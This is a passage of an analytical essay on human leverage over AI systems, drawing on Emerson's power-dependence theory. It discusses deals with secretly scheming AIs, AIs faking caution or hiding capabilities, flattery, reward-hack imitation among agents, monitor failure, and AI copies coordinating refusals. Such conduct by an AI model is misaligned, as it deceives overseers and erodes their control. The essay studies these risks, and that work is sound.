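People could also make deals with particular AI systems without changing the law. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers systems that secretly pursue their own goals but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system can expect a more capable one to replace it. People can make it an offer now, whereas its successor cannot agree to anything before it exists. The system might hope that the successor will take power and share its goals,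 or reward it for its help, but the successor may well want something else.

Under the proposed deal, the developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. In return, the system would reveal its hidden goals, stop sabotaging safety research and report the security flaws it knows about. The trustees could spend the money on anything harmless the system wants. Most of the money would not be paid out until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its word. The system would gain an interest in people staying in charge, because it could lose the money if another AI took over.

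The main difficulty is getting the system to believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AI systems are very vulnerable to deception because people control so much of what the systems see and remember. A developer testing a model could invent the foundation, its trustees and its record of past payments. A system that admits to hidden goals during negotiations may also forget the conversation, while the developer keeps the transcript.

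One response is to choose deals that require less trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends giving priority to deals that people can verifiably complete soon. For example, a developer could provide some computing time as soon as the system reports a genuine security flaw. But once the system has its reward, only the prospect of another deal gives it a reason to keep cooperating, so the developer must always have something else it wants from the system.

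### Training AI systems to be cheap to satisfy

How much a deal must offer depends on what the system wants. Suppose a system values every extra unit of resources equally and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Even if it trusts people completely, it will want at least half the universe in return for not attempting a takeover.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to care less and less about each additional dollar. Such a system would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. In the main example, the value it places on having w dollars is

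1 − e^(−0.01w)

This value rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1, even for the whole universe, so an even chance of a successful rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Suppose the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised. A promise of x dollars is then worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about 394. If the system discounts future payments by 10% a year, this equals a wage of about ten cents a day.

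The system's confidence that it will be paid matters far more than the sum offered. By the same formula, a system that thinks payment is 90% likely would need only about $81, but one that thinks it is 49% likely would prefer rebellion to any amount. Forethought recommends offering much more than the minimum, partly because developers may misjudge how much the system trusts them.

Such training makes a risky takeover a poor way for the system to get what it wants. In Emerson's terms, it lowers the availability of what the system wants outside its relationship with people, and it also makes the system easier to reward. None of the subordinates in Emerson's examples could do this. A group can honour its best member, but it cannot decide beforehand how much that member will care about honours or how little will be enough.

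It is uncertain whether training can reliably produce such a want. Developers cannot safely give a system a real chance to take over the world and see what it does, but they could train it on gambles of less than $1,000 and test it on gambles of up to $100,000. Forethought reports early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous ones. But a system that already had ambitious goals might fake caution until it had a real opportunity to take over.

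If a system learns to want rewards that only its developer can supply, it depends on the developer. Users, workers and governments then gain power over the system only if they can influence what the developer gives or withholds.

### When a wish for approval amounts to alignment

Developers could instead train a system to want people's approval, which costs even less to give than ten cents a day. They already train systems on human ratings, but this may not make a system want approval, because it can learn to want something else that usually earned good ratings.

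Suppose one tutoring system wants good ratings from its students and another wants them to learn. As long as students give high ratings for honest criticism, the two tutors behave alike. But if a student has written a bad essay and would give a higher rating for praise, the first tutor will praise the essay and the second will explain what is wrong with it.

An AI tutor that wants ratings from its students depends on them, and they have power over it in Emerson's sense because they can withhold those ratings. A tutor that wants its students to learn is aligned with them, at least about learning, so they have little resistance to overcome when they ask for help. Students can get whatever they demand from the dependent tutor, including undeserved praise, while the aligned tutor may refuse such demands for their own good.

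The difference would shrink if a system wanted only the approval people would still give after learning all the relevant facts. It would then gain nothing by deceiving them. But this preference is hard to train, because human raters can judge only by what they know at the time.

A wish for approval also protects people less than care for their welfare would. In Mohseni's model, a wish that only people can satisfy makes an AI less independent of them, whereas care for their welfare makes it more aligned. An AI that wanted approval would need people to give it, but they would not have to be free or prosperous. Mohseni observes that domesticated species survive on terms set by the stronger partner, which controls their reproduction. People might live on similar terms if an AI kept them for their approval.

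A system may also want things besides approval. Forethought raises this problem with training systems to value points that people award. Awarding points costs nothing, but a system might also want paperclips, and wanting points would not stop it from rebelling to get paperclips. Forethought prefers offering money or computing power, which are likely to appeal to a system whatever it wants because they are useful for almost any goal.

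### Flattery and approval that measures the wrong thing

If approval is the reward, flattery may be the easiest way to earn it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Users in the study by Sharma and colleagues also approved unusually often of conversations that risked disempowering them.

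Mohseni works out what happens if an AI cares about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, which could be approval. Let ψ be the weight that the stand-in gives to actual welfare. The rest of it is a constant that nothing people receive can change. If the AI gives this stand-in a weight of α, it bargains exactly like an AI that cares about welfare itself with a weight of

αψ / (1 − α + αψ)

If an AI has an α of 0.9 and the stand-in tracks welfare perfectly (ψ = 1), its effective alignment is also 0.9. Effective alignment falls to 0.82 if ψ is 0.5 and to 0.47 if ψ is 0.1. In the earlier example with a capability of 10, a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power needed an alignment of 0.87. Of these three cases, only the first meets that requirement.

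Flattery could be worse than the formula implies. Mohseni assumes that the part of the measure unrelated to welfare stays fixed. If flattery can raise it, the AI has a reason to divert effort and resources from helping people to flattering them.

A partial remedy is to reward AI systems for results that people have had time to check. Forethought suggests rewarding some work only once people can evaluate it, auditing selected parts in depth, and having a different AI system criticise the rest. Delaying the reward lets people catch advice that turns out badly for the user, but not a false belief that the user never has reason to question.

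### Rewards from other AI systems

People have little leverage if an AI system can get the same rewards from other AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how a corporation run by AI could employ other AI systems, even ones with quite different goals. The corporation would limit what they were allowed to do and let them spend a small part of its resources as they liked. This freedom to spend is much the same reward that people would offer in a deal. Other AI systems may also offer esteem. If a system wants a good judge to admire its proofs, another AI system may be a better judge than any person.

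Forethought replies that a cautious system will prefer the payer it trusts most. If it thinks people are 51% likely to pay $394 and an outsider is at most 50% likely to pay at all, it will choose the $394 even if the outsider offers the universe. The system may well trust people more, because they can build a public record of keeping promises. An outsider's offer could also be a test set by the developer.

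But by the same reasoning, the outsider has the advantage if it can provide its reward at once. An AI system does not need to trust an AI-run corporation that hands over computing power before asking for any work. People would then have to reward the system just as promptly, or offer something that the corporation cannot. Developers could try to train a system to want the esteem of people in particular, so that praise from other AI systems would not satisfy it. Other AI systems would then not be a rival source of esteem, as long as the system did not learn to value esteem in general.

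### When a reward brings authority

Some rewards give the recipient control over the giver. A child who lets a playmate be captain may be more welcome in the game, but the captain now decides what they play. Praising an AI system carries little of this risk, but giving it property carries more, because the system could use the property to buy computing power, weapons or political influence.

Forethought compares its small payments to AI systems to the expensive wine a dictator gives his generals. The generals already command troops, so the wine hardly improves their chances in a coup, but it may make them less inclined to attempt one. AI systems that run companies and advise governments would likewise gain little power from a few cents a day. A very cautious system would also be reluctant to make the risky investments that could turn a small income into a fortune. This argument does not cover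 systems that need large payments.

It also does not cover general property rights, under which a system could keep whatever it earned. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system might use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer feared or needed people. They still expect the rights to reduce danger overall, because in their model a system with enough power to benefit from the rights would attack immediately without them. At worst, the rights would postpone the conflict. That conclusion depends on how likely an attack is without rights. If monitoring and restrictions could restrain such a system for years, letting it accumulate property could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

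They would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and could require them to disclose how they use computing power. Salib and Goldstein would withhold any right to reproduce freely or to keep their activities private. A system that owns property can pay fines, which should reflect how much power it gained from a violation, since the violation may not yet have harmed anyone. These rules need an enforcer that AI systems cannot buy or overpower. Mohseni points out that if the enforcer is an AI, people's safety depends on whether that AI cares about them.

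### Selection for systems that keep more for themselves

Even if developers succeed in building AI systems that value people enough to share resources with them, these systems may lose out to others that share nothing. Mohseni models a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave people a share of their resources, and misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors catch some of the misaligned variants and take away part of what they have. The misaligned variants spread if their expected loss from monitoring is smaller than the share that aligned variants give up.

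The monitors may themselves be AI systems from the same population. As misaligned variants spread, fewer monitors do their job, and the chance of detection falls. Suppose that aligned variants leave people 25% of their resources, that monitors catch half of the misaligned variants when these are very rare, and that a caught variant loses 80% of its resources.

| Misaligned share of the population | Chance of detection | Expected loss of a misaligned variant | Share an aligned variant gives up | Which grows faster |
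|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 50% | 40% | 25% | Aligned |
| 20% | 40% | 32% | 25% | Aligned |
| 37.5% | 31.25% | 25% | 25% | Neither |
| 50% | 25% | 20% | 25% | Misaligned |

The tipping point is therefore 37.5%. Misaligned variants die out if their share is below that and take over if it is above. If monitors caught only 30% of misaligned variants even at the start, the expected loss would be 24%, and misaligned variants would spread however rare they were. If aligned variants left people only 5%, the tipping point would rise to 87.5%, because a smaller gift puts aligned variants at less of a disadvantage. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. In this example, the chance of detection would then stay at 50%, and misaligned variants would die out whatever their share.

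One generous AI system cannot make up for the rest. If several systems care about people, each would rather another did the giving, since it values people's welfare whichever system provides for them. The one that cares most gives first, keeps less for itself and therefore grows more slowly. In Mohseni's model, if even one system with resources is insufficiently aligned, the human share eventually falls to a level that gives people a standard of living no higher than they had before AI.

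These results depend on the assumption that systems spread by keeping resources. Today, companies run more copies of a system when customers pay for it, so a system that gave its customers nothing would spread poorly. Mohseni counts losing customers, or being retired by a developer, as a penalty like any other. As long as people decide which systems run, they can therefore use their money and approval to favour the ones that treat them well. But people can only reward the behaviour they see. Mohseni also shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, capable systems have reason to hide their abilities, whether or not they are aligned, provided that hiding them takes little effort and is hard to detect.

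## Coalitions: leaving AI systems no other source

In Emerson's fourth operation, the weaker parties act as one, so the stronger party can no longer turn from one to another. People can try to ensure that an AI system gets what it already seeks only on terms they have agreed together, without having to make it seek something new from them.

An AI company looking for a data centre site can play ten towns off against each other if each bargains separately. If the towns agree to accept only the same terms, the company has to deal with them as a single seller. This gives the towns more power over the company, though the company keeps its power over them because they want its taxes as much as before.

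Emerson's condition for a coalition was that its members can enjoy together what the stronger party provides. All ten towns would benefit if the company agreed to build quieter, cleaner generators everywhere. But the taxes from a single data centre go to one town unless the ten agree to share them, so each town has a reason to make its own deal.

### Rules as the demands of a coalition

Emerson traced both rules and authority to coalition formation. He distinguished norms, which a group's members expect everyone to follow, from role prescriptions, which they expect only people in certain positions to follow. He called both the "voice" of a collective actor. Someone who holds an office has a duty as well as a right to speak for the group.

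Emerson did not discuss machines, but his account implies that a law requiring AI companies to report accidents is only as strong as the coalition that would act against a company that hid one. That coalition might include courts, customers, insurers and competitors that did report their accidents. If all of them would keep dealing with the offender, the law has little force. Even a united coalition has no power, in Emerson's sense, over a party that needs nothing from its members.

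Like Emerson's dean, an inspector can count on support when demanding accident records but would lose it by demanding free computing time for a relative.

In Emerson's ideal group, members also expect the right conduct of themselves. A professor may hand in grades on time because she believes professors should, regardless of what the dean might do. Rules that people impose on AI systems lack this internal support. Developers try to provide it by training systems to treat the rules as their own. Where that training works, people are relying on alignment rather than on a coalition, and they need the coalition most where the training fails.

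### When weak players unite in the laboratory

Researchers have tested coalitions with small groups of people who bargain over points or money. *Social Exchange Networks*, a review of such experiments by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, describes the usual design. One strong player can deal with several weak players, but not with all of them in the same round, so the weak players underbid one another to avoid being left out. If they unite, they make a joint offer and divide the proceeds equally.

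Karen Cook and Mary Gillmore found in 1984 that two weak players tended to unite against a stronger one, and did so more often when the inequality was greater. The strong player and the coalition then shared the profits almost equally, as Emerson's theory predicts.

But a coalition gives its members a reason to leave. Suppose a strong player needs deals with two of four weak players. Three of them can force it to bargain by uniting, since only one other partner remains. The fourth can stay outside, ask for slightly less than the coalition does, and be sure of a deal. If everyone hopes to be the fourth, no coalition forms. Brent Simpson and Michael Macy allowed this kind of free-riding in a 2001 experiment. Coalitions again reduced the inequality, and those with more members than they needed were more stable than theory predicted. Neuhofer and colleagues suggest that each member may have stayed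 because they expected others to leave in the next round.

Uniting helps weak players only in some networks. Simpson and Willer (2005), in *The Structural Embeddedness of Collective Goods*, compared networks where one deal rules out another with networks where a player can make every deal independently. When the strong player had to leave someone out, coalitions raised the weak players' earnings enough to leave the strong player with less than half. Uniting made no difference when the strong player could deal with everyone, because the weak players had not been competing.

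This suggests that a coalition would help towns competing for one data centre more than it would help customers of a chatbot company. The company can serve all its customers at once, so they don't have to underbid each other. They could still threaten to leave together, but the threat would work only if they could do without the service.

In most early experiments, people who could not trade with each other could not communicate either, which made many coalitions impossible. Bonacich (2000), in *Patterns of Coalitions in Exchange Networks*, used a design that made trading and uniting equally natural. Participants started with different resources. Two people with complementary resources could trade, and people who together controlled a resource could withhold it from everyone else. Coalitions largely followed Bonacich's model, but competitors also united in some cases where the model did not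 predict it.

A National Science Foundation summary of Bonacich's project describes two ways his model went beyond Emerson's. Weak parties might unite even if they had no trading partner in common. Trading partners might also form a coalition with each other to make an unstable network more predictable. For AI, this means electricians and chip engineers could act together even though they work for different firms, but a firm might also side with its AI supplier against other customers.

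### The temptation to side with the strong

Oliver (1980), in *Selective Incentives in an Apex Game*, studied a game in which three weak players chose between uniting and siding with one strong player. In each round, $2.70 went either to the strong player and one weak partner, or to all three weak players together. The strong player was a student Oliver had hired to follow a script. He usually offered an even split to one weak player and chose a different one each round.

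| Outcome of a round | Strong player | Weak players |
|---|---|---|
| One weak player accepts an even split | $1.35 | $1.35 for one, nothing for the other two |
| The weak players unite and share equally | Nothing | $0.90 each |

A weak player who sides with the strong one earns 45 cents more than by uniting with the other weak players. But if one of the three does this in every round and they take turns, each averages only 45 cents a round, half of what they would earn by uniting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Salib and Goldstein described between people and AI systems.

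Eighteen groups of three students played nine rounds each. In half the groups, the weak players had no way to punish one who sided with the strong player, and they united in about 20% of rounds. In the other groups, each weak player could fine the others up to 90 cents in total after every round, anonymously and at no cost, and the weak players united in 62% of rounds. One full fine would cut a defector's $1.35 to 45 cents, so siding with the strong player no longer paid.

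The groups that fined most were not the ones that united most, because groups that learned early to cooperate rarely needed heavy fines. The fines also changed how players saw the game. Afterwards, 81% of players who could fine thought that repeatedly uniting was the best way to earn money, compared with 15% of the others. Nearly half of the players who could fine felt sorry for the strong player, while none of the others did.

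Oliver also explains when threats cost less than rewards. Suppose n people could join a coalition, m of them do, and persuading each person takes an incentive worth M. Rewarding everyone who joins costs M × m, while punishing everyone who stays out costs M × (n − m). If 98 of 100 workers join a strike and M is $50, the rewards cost $4,900 and the punishments $100. A coalition that needs nearly everyone should therefore threaten those who stay out, while one that needs only a few members can afford to pay them.

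These experiments show that weak parties can unite even when each is tempted not to, and that penalties help. But the experiments probably make uniting look easier than it would be against AI. The groups were small, and Neuhofer and colleagues note that coalitions formed more readily in small networks than in large ones. The strong player also could not learn to do without the weak ones, whereas AI companies are trying to build systems that can learn to do without people.

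### Why being needed is not enough

Mohseni shows that when several identical groups of people can each supply an input to an AI population but do not unite, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI population needs the input.

Suppose three groups can each make all the chips an AI population needs, and the population would give up as much as 40% of all resources rather than go without. Each group would be as well off with 5% as with no deal. If one group asks for 30%, another can offer the same chips for 25%, and the bidding continues until the share is close to 5%. If the AI population needed chips so badly that it would give up 90%, the groups would still bid each other down to about 5%. If the groups united, they could ask for anything up to the most the AI population would give up.

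A chokepoint is an input that the stronger party needs and can get from only one supplier or united group. In Mohseni's model, being needed keeps people above their old standard of living only if no one can undercut them.

The result depends on any one group being able to meet the whole demand. When there are too few suppliers for that, they don't have to undercut one another. This is why electricians who build data centres can command higher pay today without a coalition. Their advantage will shrink as more people train for the work or machines take it over, whereas a coalition could in principle limit supply for longer.

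### Who holds the leverage

Applying this reasoning to the main things AI needs gives different answers about who has leverage:

| Input | Who could withhold it | Where AI companies could turn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The chip maker TSMC, its main equipment suppliers, or their governments | Less advanced chips, existing stocks, new factories after several years |
| Data centre sites | A town or a state | Another town, state or country |
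| Electricity | Grid operators, regulators and power station workers | Their own generators, or places with spare power |
| Skilled building work | Unions or a whole trade | Non-union workers, newly trained workers, eventually robots |

Chips are the nearest thing to a chokepoint, because few firms can make the best ones and newcomers need years to catch up. Data centre sites are the opposite, since many places are suitable. Electricity is in between, because a company that needs a large supply soon may have few choices, but one that can wait or move has many.

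Fewer people usually control a more effective chokepoint. In Mohseni's calculated example, a small elite controls computing and its supply chain. The elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI gives no weight to anyone's welfare. The rest of the population needs the AI to be highly aligned well before that point. The example assumes that the rest also have less bargaining power and more to lose if bargaining fails.

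So the leverage belongs to whoever controls the chokepoint, and other people benefit only if that party has a reason to share. A chip company might use its position to charge more, and a government might use it to gain an advantage over a rival state. Neither has to demand anything for the public. Mohseni compares this with states that depend little on taxes, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. A government with a large income from selling access to chips could become less accountable in the same way.

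Emerson's theory suggests how others might gain a share of the power that a chokepoint gives its holder. The holder depends on people too, and anyone it cannot easily replace has some influence over how it uses that power. A chip maker such as TSMC needs foreign equipment and customers, so a supplier of machines that no other firm makes can set conditions for it. An elected government needs votes, so a majority of voters can remove it, though one voter can do little alone. People without this kind of influence have to rely on those who have it.

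### Union agreements on AI

An American labour agreement from 2025 shows what a coalition of workers can withhold. In July, members of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA approved a contract with major video game companies after a strike of nearly eleven months. The contract requires companies to get performers' consent before digitally replicating their voice or likeness. Performers can also suspend their consent to the use of replicas for new material during a strike.

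Without this last term, a studio that already had a replica of an actor could keep producing new lines while the actor was on strike, so the actor's own past work would help to break the strike. The contract lets the union withhold part of that earlier work. But companies may still be able to use non-union performers, actors abroad, or synthetic voices that do not imitate anyone in particular, so the coalition protects the sale of recognisable voices better than it protects voice acting as an occupation.

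Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024 and stopped the loading and unloading of ships along both coasts. In February 2025 their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, ratified a six-year contract that limits automation in ports. Shipping companies cannot replace so many dockworkers quickly, although they can send some cargo through other ports. The dispute was about automation in general more than AI.

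Both unions bargained with employers, not with AI systems. That suits present conditions, because employers decide whether to buy the systems. The agreements also concern work that employers still need people to do. A strike by performers would put little pressure on a company that had stopped using human performances.

### The data centre votes

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

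The voters are withholding land and local permission from developers and from the AI companies that would use the buildings. Within a town, the vote works as a coalition because it binds even landowners who would like to sell to a developer. The towns do not form a coalition with each other, since forty refusals in one night do not oblige the next town to refuse. Each refusal also makes the remaining sites more valuable, so a town that accepts can ask for more money.

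The voters' concerns also differed from those of people who worry about the power of AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports anger about utility bills and pollution, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds concern about local control. A developer could meet many of these objections by paying for its own clean power. That would help the town but leave people just as dependent on AI.

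State governments could stop their towns from undercutting one another. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, describes how the issue reached the state level in Texas. Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who was elected to the US Senate, had called for Texas to end its sales tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. The exemption shows how places compete for data centres. If Texas ended it, developers could move to a state that kept one, so the problem of defection would shift from towns to states.

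### The proposed Manchester Compact

States face the same problem with one another, and an international agreement could reduce it. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

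The compact does not yet withhold anything. If states adopted it and backed it with law, they could refuse permission to sell or run AI systems whose developers did not disclose incidents or allow independent checks. Developers need customers and places to operate, so this could put strong pressure on them if the states with the largest markets joined.

The compact most needs the United States and China, which have the leading developers and are also the most able to defect. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report drawing on Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable as obstacles. If both countries stayed out, their developers could keep building under looser rules at home and accept whatever terms they had to in order to sell abroad.

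Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This protects British firms from being the only ones restricted, but it also means Britain is asking others to join a coalition before committing itself in law. In experiments by Henry Walker and David Willer, which Neuhofer and colleagues describe, people were more willing to form a coalition when told that other weak players endorsed it. The researchers had invented the endorsements, so the effect came from believing that others would join. A British law could be more credible evidence of Britain's commitment than a speech.

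Oliver's experiment suggests adding a penalty for states that stay out. The obvious one is to refuse them chips or market access. But this could be expensive for the states that impose it, whereas Oliver's students paid nothing to fine one another. An agreement limited to the states that control the chip supply would need fewer members, and they could detect defection more easily. It would also give those few states most of the leverage.

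### When AI agents copy one another

AI systems may also act together, which would leave people without alternatives. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents that tested whether cheating spreads among them. The agents wrote code that had to pass several tests, one of which was faulty. They could honestly report the fault, or submit correct code and accept that it would fail that test. They cheated if they wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

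When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could see what others had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Other models also copied cheats, though some did so less often. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

Rejecting the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record copied it. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour it was 44%, compared with 2% among the rest.

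This is imitation, not a coalition. Each agent could pass the faulty test by cheating, whether or not the others did. The agents made no common demand and withheld nothing to get one met. When an agent that had cheated endorsed the cheat in the team's chat, it made no difference, but a warning from an honest agent reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Members of a coalition would be more likely to listen to each other than to someone urging them to defect.

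The agents seem to have responded mainly to a method that worked and to signs that it had passed the automatic check. In one experiment, showing agents a working cheat made them cheat more often, but saying that it came from an accepted teammate did not increase cheating further. In another, though, agents copied a teammate's cheat slightly more often than one presented as their own earlier attempt. All the tasks were programming problems, and researchers planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

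Imitation can still weaken people's position. Someone who gives work to many agents because a few may cheat has fewer honest alternatives if cheating spreads. Availability, as Emerson defines it, doesn't depend on whether suppliers agreed to behave alike or just happen to. But imitators have no reason to hold out against a better offer. If people repair the faulty test, an agent that was only copying a useful trick can pass by writing correct code, whereas a coalition would keep pressing its demand.

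### What a coalition of AI systems would need

An AI coalition would have to make a common demand and keep its members from accepting separate offers. People struggle with the second part, but AI systems with shared goals might not. Suppose the weak players in Oliver's game are three copies of a system that care only about their total earnings, not which copy gets the money. They would earn $2.70 by uniting and $1.35 by siding with the strong player, so they would unite without any fines.

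Copies of one model need not share goals in this way. If each copy wants a reward for itself, it faces the same temptation as Oliver's students, and people can offer it a separate deal. Redwood Research has proposed deals with AI systems for reporting other systems' misbehaviour, which would be easier to make with such a copy. A developer could therefore make coalitions less likely by training systems to care about their own narrow tasks, and by using models with different training to check one another. Using different models may not be enough, however, because the earlier results on correlated errors suggest that even models from different companies can be much alike.

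Communication makes coordination easier, but copies of an AI system may not need it. Two copies that reason the same way may reach the same decision without exchanging a message, so all the copies might refuse the same instruction even if people ban communication between them. This would have the effect of a coalition if the copies refused in order to obtain something and each correctly expected the others to do the same.

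### People who side with AI systems

A human coalition against AI systems has to expect some people to join the other side. In Oliver's game, the strong player needed only one partner, and offered that partner more than the union could. An AI company, or later an AI population, could offer a town new schools, a state military help, or a group of engineers very high pay, and each could accept without wanting to harm anyone else.

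How much a defection matters depends on what the defector can supply. If a thousand towns can each provide a site, one defector is enough to weaken the coalition. But outsiders who side with AI can't supply an advanced chip if the coalition controls the only factories that make it. A coalition should therefore recruit the people who can replace the input before trying to recruit everyone.

Some people may side with AI because they rely on it. The users Sharma and colleagues identified as unable to function without an AI assistant would probably oppose a coalition that threatened to switch it off. A coalition could reduce their opposition by giving them other help first. The less the coalition's members depend on AI, the longer they can hold out together.

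### People and AI systems against other AI systems

People can also gain by dividing the stronger side. Suppose people and two AI systems with different goals are competing for control of a resource. No party can win alone, but any two can defeat the third. Oliver points out that such a three-player game has no real imbalance of power, because everyone is equally useful as a partner. People could be far less capable than either system and still be in as strong a position, as long as their support decided the outcome.

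That position is fragile. If one system becomes able to defeat the other two parties together, it no longer needs a partner. If the two systems come to share goals, they may always choose each other. And if people's support adds nothing, the two systems have only each other to bargain with. People therefore have an interest in keeping AI systems varied in their goals and roughly equal in strength, and in keeping control of something that could decide a conflict between them.

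Everyday monitoring is a milder form of the same coalition. The AI reviewer in Vaid's study caught nearly every cheat, and cheating in the large networks stayed at 12% instead of 30% when honest agents warned their neighbours. People can use such systems against others that misbehave, but they cannot pick one company's models as permanent allies. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which systems behave well may depend on the setting.

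An alliance with an AI system is also likely to favour the member who depends least on the alliance, as the coalitions in Emerson's experiments did. If people need an AI ally to detect or stop every hostile system, but the ally could do well without them, the ally can set the terms. People are safer if they have several allies they can replace, or one that needs something from them that its rivals cannot provide.

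## Force, and how a stronger party can block the four operations

A town that refuses a site to an AI company withholds something the company wants. A state could go further and harm the company, for example by ordering it to switch off its servers. Emerson's four operations do not treat force separately. They also describe how an unequal relation can become more equal, but not how the stronger party can keep it unequal. A 1964 revision of the theory covers both.

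### Blau's four alternatives to compliance

In *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, Blau (1964) described four options for people who need a service that someone else can supply. They can offer something the supplier wants in return, get the service elsewhere, take it by force, or learn to do without it. If they cannot or will not do any of these, they must comply with the supplier's wishes, because the supplier can stop the service if they refuse.

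Suppose that farmers irrigate their fields from a neighbour's well. Blau did not match the two lists item by item, but they correspond roughly as follows:

| Blau's alternative | What the farmers could do | Emerson's operation |
|---|---|---|
| Offer something in return | Give the neighbour labour that he comes to rely on | Status, or coalition if they offer their labour only as a group |
| Get it elsewhere | Dig another well | Alternatives |
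| Take it by force | Seize the well | None, though a coalition may make it possible |
| Do without | Grow crops that need no irrigation | Withdrawal |

Coalition fits the list least neatly because it can involve force. Blau thought that unions and working-class parties make employers depend on them for labour, as Emerson's fourth operation describes, but can also coerce employers by occupying a factory or winning control of the government.

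Blau found Emerson's basic idea suggestive but called the focus on balancing operations "unfortunate" because it drew attention away from how power becomes unequal. Emerson asked what could restore balance to an unequal relation, while Blau asked what conditions produce the inequality and answered that all four alternatives must be missing. They differ partly in emphasis, since Emerson's definition of dependence also implies where power comes from. But Blau's question is more practical for people who do not yet depend on an AI system. A school considering an AI tutor, for example, can ask which of the four alternatives it would still have after five years of using the tutor.

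Blau also suggested measuring dependence as the difference in value between what a supplier provides and the next best option. Suppose a job is worth 100 to an employee and the best alternative is worth 70. The employer can impose pay cuts or unpleasant duties worth up to 30 before the employee does better by leaving. If the employer cuts pay by 20, only 10 of this power remains. An AI company that raises its prices uses up its power over customers in the same way. To get it back, the company must improve its service or make the alternatives worse.

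People can therefore protect themselves by accepting no more from a supplier than they could get elsewhere. A law firm that uses an AI model no better than those several companies offer does not depend on any one of them, but it gives up whatever the best model would have added.

A supplier does not gain power just by having something attractive to offer. In Blau's example, other employers can tempt us with better jobs, but only our present employer can take away a salary we are used to. By this reasoning, a new AI service has no power over people who have never used it, however good it is.

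### Whether dependence already includes force

Emerson thought his theory covered more than rewards. In 1959 the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven had listed several bases of power, including the ability to reward people and the ability to punish them. Emerson wrote in a footnote that his notion of dependence was broad enough to cover "most if not all" of the forms on their list.

Force could make one party depend on another. A robbery victim wants to stay unharmed, and for the moment only the robber can grant that, so the victim depends on the robber. Blau wrote that the threat of punishment creates dependence indirectly. Similarly, an AI system that acts as if it wants to keep running depends more on people who can switch it off.

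This broad definition is consistent, but it covers two situations that give an AI system different incentives. A system that needs people's services benefits if they survive and keep working. A system that only needs to avoid the damage people could do, which Mohseni's model represents by γ, would be better off if they lost the ability to do it.

### How people use coercion in experiments

Blau's list mentions force, but exchange theorists did not study it much. The sociologist Linda Molm writes in *Punishment and coercion* (1997) that Blau explicitly left coercive power out of his account of exchange, and that Emerson did so implicitly. She spent ten years studying what happens when people can punish as well as reward one another. She began with five experiments comparing the two kinds of power, described in *The early research*, and then built and tested a theory to explain the results.

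The participants typically formed networks of four. Without negotiating, each could benefit or harm a partner and then see how the partner responded. Dealing with one partner meant passing over another. Molm explains in *A theory of coercion in social exchange* that participants could not change the network or avoid a partner's punishments.

People in every position rarely punished anyone, though those who received few rewards had the most to gain from putting pressure on a partner. This was a problem for Emerson's theory, which assumed that people who have an advantage will use it. In *The structural determination of power use*, Molm argues that the assumption holds for rewards but not for punishments. Someone with two willing partners withholds rewards from one by dealing with the other, perhaps without intending any pressure, but nobody punishes a partner as a side effect in this way.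 To use punishment well, people must notice when a partner fails to reward them and respond consistently.

This explains why people might punish clumsily, but not why they hardly punished, or why they gave up before punishment could work. In *Dependence and risk*, Molm attributes this to fear of loss. A person who gets little from a partner may lose even that if the partner retaliates. In *The effects of coercion*, she adds that people were also held back by their dependence on the partner and by ideas of fairness. Fairness may be a particular problem for the weak. In a related 1994 study, Molm, Quist and Wiseley found that people who were coerced thought it fairer when the partner coercing them had a power advantage.

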